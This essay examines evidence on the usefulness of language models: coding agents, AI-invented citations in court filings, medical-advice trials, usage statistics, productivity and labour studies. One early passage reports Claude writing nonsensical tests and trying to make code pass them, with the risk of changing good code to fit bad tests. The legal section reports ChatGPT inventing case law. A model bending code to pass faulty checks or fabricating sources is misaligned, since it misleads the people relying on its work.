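Even in programming, a check covers only what someone thought to check. Karpathy had an agent build MenuGen, an app that generates pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. Users signed in with Google and bought credits through Stripe, and the agent's code matched payments to users by email address. Anyone who used a different address for each service might never have received the credits they paid for. A test with the same address in both places would have passed. Karpathy had to insist on a permanent ID for each user, a design decision that no error message would have prompted.

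The tests may be faulty. In the discussion of Hasufell's post, a Haskell programmer describes building a prototype with Claude Opus 4.6 in a few days, when the team had allowed a few weeks. The programmer wrote the central logic by hand and had Claude write the tests. Some of the tests turned out to be nonsensical, and Claude had been struggling to make them pass. With a less careful reviewer, the model would have changed good code to fit a bad test. When one model writes both the code and the tests, the same misunderstanding can also get into both, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong.

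Karpathy also complains that working code from agents is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He couldn't get models to simplify a small program for training language models. If he is right that training rewards code for working and has no good reward for elegance, this supports the theory, though the evidence is the experience of one programmer, albeit a very experienced one. It also means that the 5% chance of a missed mistake in the invented coding task is an underestimate for code that a team has to maintain for years, because people have to read that code as well as run it.

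### Invented cases in court filings

Legal citations follow a fixed pattern of names, volumes and page numbers, so a false one is easy to write and hard to spot by eye. In 2023 two lawyers in New York filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had invented. After the other side and the court challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which had also come from ChatGPT. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, chiefly because the lawyers had stood by the fakes instead of correcting them.

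The case is an early entry in a public database, Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The count had reached 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction.

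The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counts 462, 435 and 376 for the first three quarters of 2026, and 117 for the fourth quarter by November 23. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem. The true fall is probably smaller, because older decisions are still being added to the database. It grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November but has only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been older. Figures for recent quarters will presumably keep rising as Charlotin finds more cases.

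Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database either, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI or how many mistakes went unnoticed. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations and misstatements of the law.

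Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake with what catches it:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | A free online lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated each decision |
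| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

The checks further down the table are slower and more expensive. Looking up a case takes seconds, so invented cases are now the easiest mistake to remove, but a lawyer who has removed them all still has most of the reading to do. Hicks also describes tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In these tests, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to concede or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, and these mistakes read like ordinary legal writing.

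Part of the harm falls on other people. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) cites a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who warned that such filings waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court. The lawyer responsible may be punished only lightly. In one case AFP describes, the judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite the invented citations because they were right on the merits. L is therefore smaller for a lawyer who considers only the harm to themselves than it is for everyone together, which makes skipping the check look more attractive than it should.

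### Medical advice for members of the public

The clearest measurement of the gap between a model's accuracy and its usefulness comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), doctors wrote ten scenarios about ordinary people with symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant had to choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

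The models did well when the researchers gave them the full scenario and asked the questions directly. The people using them did not.

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model during a conversation with a participant | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

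Some of the loss was unrelated to checking. In a sample of 30 conversations, Bean and colleagues found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any further symptoms. Doctors are trained to draw out such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues from this kind of evidence that medical tests of LLMs start too late, after somebody has put the case into words.

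The larger loss came after the model had mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. They had no good way to tell which ones were right. One explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another found an easy check, which was to hold back a symptom and see whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

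Automatic tests did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on relevant medical examination questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did badly on different scenarios. This is a problem for anyone hoping to train a medical assistant by Karpathy's method, because although a company can easily run a million conversations with simulated patients, the reward would measure success with patients who describe their symptoms unusually well.

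The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people who are really in pain might describe them better or worse. The researchers also collected the data between August and October 2024, before reasoning models were widespread. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between what a model can do alone and what people get from it.

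Newer systems still make serious mistakes when researchers test them without real users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI launched for medical questions in January 2026 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, though it recognised classic ones such as strokes. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the prompt mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of such failure to the form of the test rather than to the models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes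 underestimated urgency and made major safety errors.

### What better tools and expert users change

A tool helps most when it turns a slow check into a fast one. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that published Hicks's guide, lets AI assistants search its collection of court records, so a model can look up a case before citing it. This should nearly eliminate invented cases, but it doesn't ensure that the model describes a case correctly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that searched real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are probably better now, but in *United States v. Farris* a lawyer has since had to answer to an appeals court after using one, CoCounsel.

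Expert users check faster and miss fewer mistakes, but they also do the job faster without help. Suppose an expert needs 20 minutes to check the invented brief and misses 5% of mistakes instead of 20%. The net saving rises from 2 minutes to 31. If the expert could also write the brief faster unaided, so that a success saves 40 minutes instead of 60, the net saving drops to 13 minutes. That may be why one of the LessWrong commenters found the models less useful to expert coders.

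Expertise doesn't guarantee good checking, either. Bean and colleagues describe an earlier study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors who didn't, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Another study found much the same with radiologists reading chest X-rays. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that the models made doctors more accurate, but that doctors sometimes relied on them when they shouldn't have.

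The net-time formula ignores the chance that a check rejects a correct answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a doctor reviewing it accepts 85% of its correct answers, corrects half of its wrong ones, and replaces every correct answer they reject with a wrong one. Together they are right 81.5% of the time, which is worse than the model alone. A test suite rarely rejects working code. A doctor who disagrees with a correct diagnosis has no passing test to point out the mistake, and may not learn that the model was right until the patient comes back.

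## What people use the systems for and what they gain

If people used models only for tasks where a program can check the answer, coding would dominate their requests. AI companies keep records of these requests, and the two most detailed published accounts differ widely on the share that involves programming.

### Shares of use

Anthropic regularly publishes an Economic Index, for which Claude sorts anonymised conversations by the kind of work involved. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported on a week of February conversations in Claude.ai, its chat product. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of them, while those occupations account for about 4% of American jobs.

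Use was also becoming more varied. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of conversations in November 2025 and 19% in February. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Work accounted for the remaining 46% in both months. Nearly every work task had already appeared in an earlier sample, so the extra variety came less from Claude entering new occupations than from new users asking about sports results, things to buy and home repairs. Programmers were also moving from the chat window to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic is counted separately in the March report.

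In June, Anthropic sorted conversations in chat and Cowork, its agent for office work, by what they produced for the user. About a third produced a written document, such as a report or a presentation. Another third produced a conversational answer, such as an explanation or advice, and about a sixth produced code or other technical work.

| Purpose of the conversation | Most common outputs |
|---|---|
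| Work | Documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), analyses and summaries (6%) |
| Coursework | Documents and reports (21%), explanations (20%), educational materials (11%), academic papers (6%) |
| Personal | Explanations (25%), recommendations (22%), documents (6%) |

This doesn't mean that coding halved between February and June. A question about why a program crashes counts as a computing task in the March figures, but the June method would probably record the reply as an explanation. The June breakdown also leaves out Claude Code.

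Programming is a small part of what people use ChatGPT for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists, classified about a million messages from May 2024 to June 2025. They found that 4.2% concerned programming, while practical guidance, information and writing together made up nearly 80%. By the end of the period, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work.

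OpenAI and Anthropic have different customers and measure use differently. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by the summer of 2025, while Claude's early adopters were highly technical. Anthropic's data suggest that use changes as the user base broadens, since its newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. OpenAI's sample is older and counts messages, whereas Anthropic counts conversations. OpenAI's sample also covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out employees on company plans and all the code that people write through other firms' tools.

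Hundreds of millions of people were returning to large language models each week for help with things other than programming, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the models are useful only in programming and other well-trained domains.

### Programming by people who are not programmers

Coding agents have also spread beyond software firms. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model labelled the work in each transcript and inferred the user's occupation from clues such as legal filings or clinical data among the files. It identified an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Software occupations were the largest group, followed by business and finance, the arts and media, management, and science. Outside software, the fastest growth was in management,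 sales and law.

Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of sessions. Running software made up 17%, planning or working out how a system worked 14%, and producing data analysis or prose 13%. Over the seven months, fixing code fell from 33% of sessions to 19%, while data analysis and prose together rose from about 10% to 20%.

People hand over more of a writing task to Claude Code, a coding agent, than they do in chat. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction.

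The study of Claude Code had a model judge whether users got what they wanted, and counted a success as verified only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests. In sessions that changed code, users from software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates of at least partial success were 89% and 88%.

Knowledge of the problem mattered more than occupation. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at the intermediate level and above. An accountant who had never used Python but could say exactly which rules a reconciliation script had to enforce counted as an expert. In a typical session, the user made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it.

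A model that was good only at code could still help a lawyer with problems that a short program can solve, such as finding every contract in a folder that lacks a certain clause. The lawyer supplies the knowledge of contracts, so the model's success is not evidence that it has that knowledge.

The similar success rates don't show that the benefits were similar. A lawyer's script is probably easier to write than a change to a bank's payment system, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards. Thanks from the user also counted as evidence of success, which may be why managers scored slightly above software engineers.

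### What users say they gain

People can adopt a tool without gaining from it. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied which engineers at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, started using Copilot CLI in the first four months of 2026. Copilot CLI is a command-line coding agent from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary.

Colleagues had the strongest influence, apparently more on whether engineers tried the agent than on whether they kept using it. If more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had used the agent in the previous two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were about 3.2 times as high as if none had. The odds of continuing to use it, meaning on at least five of the first 14 days, were about 1.7 times as high.

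In a survey of roughly 9,700 Claude users that Anthropic began in April, 86% said that AI made them faster and 69% said that it improved the quality of their work. But Anthropic left infrequent users out of the analysis, and the survey missed people who had tried Claude and given up. Most respondents were men, and about 30% worked in computing.

In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The difference can come from the choice of tasks. Suppose a researcher has an agent spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week to build by hand. The speed-up is large, but the researcher would never have spent a week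 on a dashboard, so the gain in value is small.

METR suspects that even the estimates of value are too high. Its own staff, who knew about earlier findings that people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest figures of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts.

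### Time spent on a task

The earlier finding that made METR wary came from its own trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 jobs that needed doing, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, the leading tools of February to June 2025.

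The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts were also wrong, having forecast time savings of almost 40%.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their result. The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, with strict standards, and the programmers knew them thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues, programmers using AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that such a server probably resembles much of the model's training data. The two results are consistent if a model helps most when the task is common and the user's own knowledge matters little.

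METR began a larger version of the trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

Neither result is statistically significant, and METR considers them very weak evidence about the size of the effect because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without it. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true gain is likely to be larger than the measured one. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have driven away other programmers.

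Experiments in other occupations found gains earlier, and with weaker models. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced a GPT-3-based assistant in 2020 and 2021. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse help. The assistant had been trained on the company's own support conversations, and the researchers think it passed the best agents' habits on to everyone else. The company had in effect created specialised training for its own support work, which the middle form of the claim says each field must do.

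Beginners don't always gain the most from ChatGPT. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Without access to ChatGPT, experienced programmers produced about as much as before, but less experienced ones wrote more and better code.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which took part in the research. One set of 18 tasks involved inventing and launching a new product, work that suited the model. Consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more of these tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced answers that graders rated over 40% better.

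The researchers deliberately chose another task that GPT-4 would get wrong. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The figures suggested one answer, but a close reading of the notes led to another. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. The same tool helped on some tasks and hurt on others, and consultants had no on-screen indication of which kind they were doing. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the tasks that models help with have changed, but consultants still have to guess which ones they are.

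In studies of older tools, the time saved per task is similar in programming and other kinds of work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) cites a review of studies on code, customer support, law, consulting and writing, in which most estimates fall between 15% and 50%. Most of those studies tested chatbots or code-completion tools. Coding agents may since have made the savings larger in programming than elsewhere, but evidence on agents is limited even for programming, and scarcer in other fields.

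Scientists report savings of a similar size. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about 17% of a 40-hour week. But these are the scientists' own estimates, and the programmers METR studied badly misjudged their own savings. Google also has an interest in the result because it sells AI tools.

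### From code written to software released

Agents have sped up the early stages of software development far more than the late ones. A programmer saves each change as a commit, then bundles related commits into a pull request for colleagues to review and accept. The team later packages the accepted code as a release for users.

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub from 2022 to 2026, combining their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which tool. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active programmer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, then agents that work beside the programmer, then agents that work alone.

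| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

With each generation of tools, the gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. Autocomplete alone raised lines of code by 228% and releases by 10%. In MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer says that programmers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. That could well be true of writing code, but the software would still reach users only a little sooner.

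To explain the decline, the researchers estimated how well extra AI output can stand in for human effort at the next stage. Their answer, an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, means that it stands in poorly. For a single stage where the two matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula is

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code that arrives, H is the human effort available to handle it, and both start at 1. The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and it would rise no further even with unlimited code. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit on how much a job can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

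The effect shrinks again once the software reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. New apps have multiplied in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracts almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

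The study's weaknesses could bias its estimates in either direction. People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the gains, though the researchers matched users on recent activity and ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check. They could judge quality only indirectly and didn't cover software that companies write for internal use. The Mack Institute at Wharton and the Chicago AI Incubator helped fund the study.

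*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from January 2021 to March 2026 on 718 firms that use Jellyfish software to track their engineers' work. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%.

The amount of finished work barely changed. Firms record each job as an issue, which they close once the code is in use, and each larger feature as an epic. Chen and Stratton found small increases in completed issues and epics that could be due to chance, and their estimates for agents rule out a rise of more than 12%. They found no sign that the issues had simply become bigger.

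After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Agents had made it easier to write code, which was already the easier part of programming, but left colleagues with more review work. Schmidt Sciences, the Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship and a Harvard programme on inequality paid for the research. Jellyfish supplied the data and checked the paper only for confidential information.

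These gains in code are much smaller than those on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues measured individuals who had chosen to use the tools, whereas Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms, including employees who never used them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues' study of Microsoft engineers falls between the two designs. They estimate that engineers who took up a command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the effect lasted through the four months of the study. Merged pull requests have been through review, so some of the extra code at Microsoft did get past that bottleneck. Most of these engineers could already use other AI tools, so the 24% is only the additional gain from agents. Microsoft sells one of the two agents in the study.

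The *Science* paper *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a classifier to detect AI-written code in more than 30 million commits by 160,097 programmers. It estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised programmers' quarterly output by 3.6%.

The engineers who build the agents are at the other extreme. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each change to OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, the 41 main contributors each did more than 24 hours' worth of work on 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

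### Finished work in other occupations

How much AI raises finished output depends on how many human steps follow the one it speeds up, and programming has several. In customer support, a resolved issue is the finished product. The 15% gain there is larger than any gain in finished work that is consistent with Chen and Stratton's data on firms that adopted coding agents. The comparison is rough, since it compares one company's staff with hundreds of firms, and a GPT-3 assistant with agents from 2025 and 2026. Still, programming can gain more than other fields at the step AI speeds up without gaining more in finished products.

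Science resembles programming in this respect. About 41% of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Ideas and analysis now come faster, but experiments take as long as before, so more hypotheses are left waiting to be tested.

According to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company produced more code per person as agents spread through it. It also closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked.

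Human attention became the limit in both kinds of work. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff had begun building tools to monitor the agents instead. Chen and Stratton found the same backlog at code review.

The figures for sales and contracts are the closest measures here of finished output outside programming, and they need some caution because Anthropic was studying its own staff and product. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as each adopted new tools. But demand for Claude was also growing, and a representative selling a product that more companies want will close more sales even without an agent.

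### Pay and jobs

Any gain large enough to matter to workers should eventually show up in their pay. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records of earnings and hours. They chose 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to help, including software development, accounting, teaching, journalism and customer support.

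By the end of 2024, chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week. Chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the 11 occupations studied, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Those occupations included software development, so programming showed no advantage over other work on these measures. Workers can easily fill a saved hour with other tasks, and employers seldom adjust pay for time savings they can't see.

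The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before coding agents were common, so the result may not hold for workers who now direct several agents at once. Chen and Stratton's data run into 2026 but cover employment rather than pay. They rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff at firms that adopted agents. Their estimate for engineers is also close to zero but much less precise, and is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8%.

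Records of people already in work can also miss jobs that employers never offered. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring. Anthropic has been filling a smaller share of its technical posts with junior people, according to Wilmers and colleagues, and its hiring managers now value judgement and autonomy more than technical knowledge.

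Armstrong and Shah (2026) led an MIT study of more than 20 companies in healthcare, retail, finance and manufacturing. They report that about half of American workers said in January 2026 that they used AI, but conclude that the effect on the quality of those workers' jobs remains largely unknown.

In the 58 companies, the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, as the bottleneck studies predict. However, all 58 were Claude customers talking to Anthropic's own economists, so the sample leaves out firms that reorganised, saw no benefit and cancelled.
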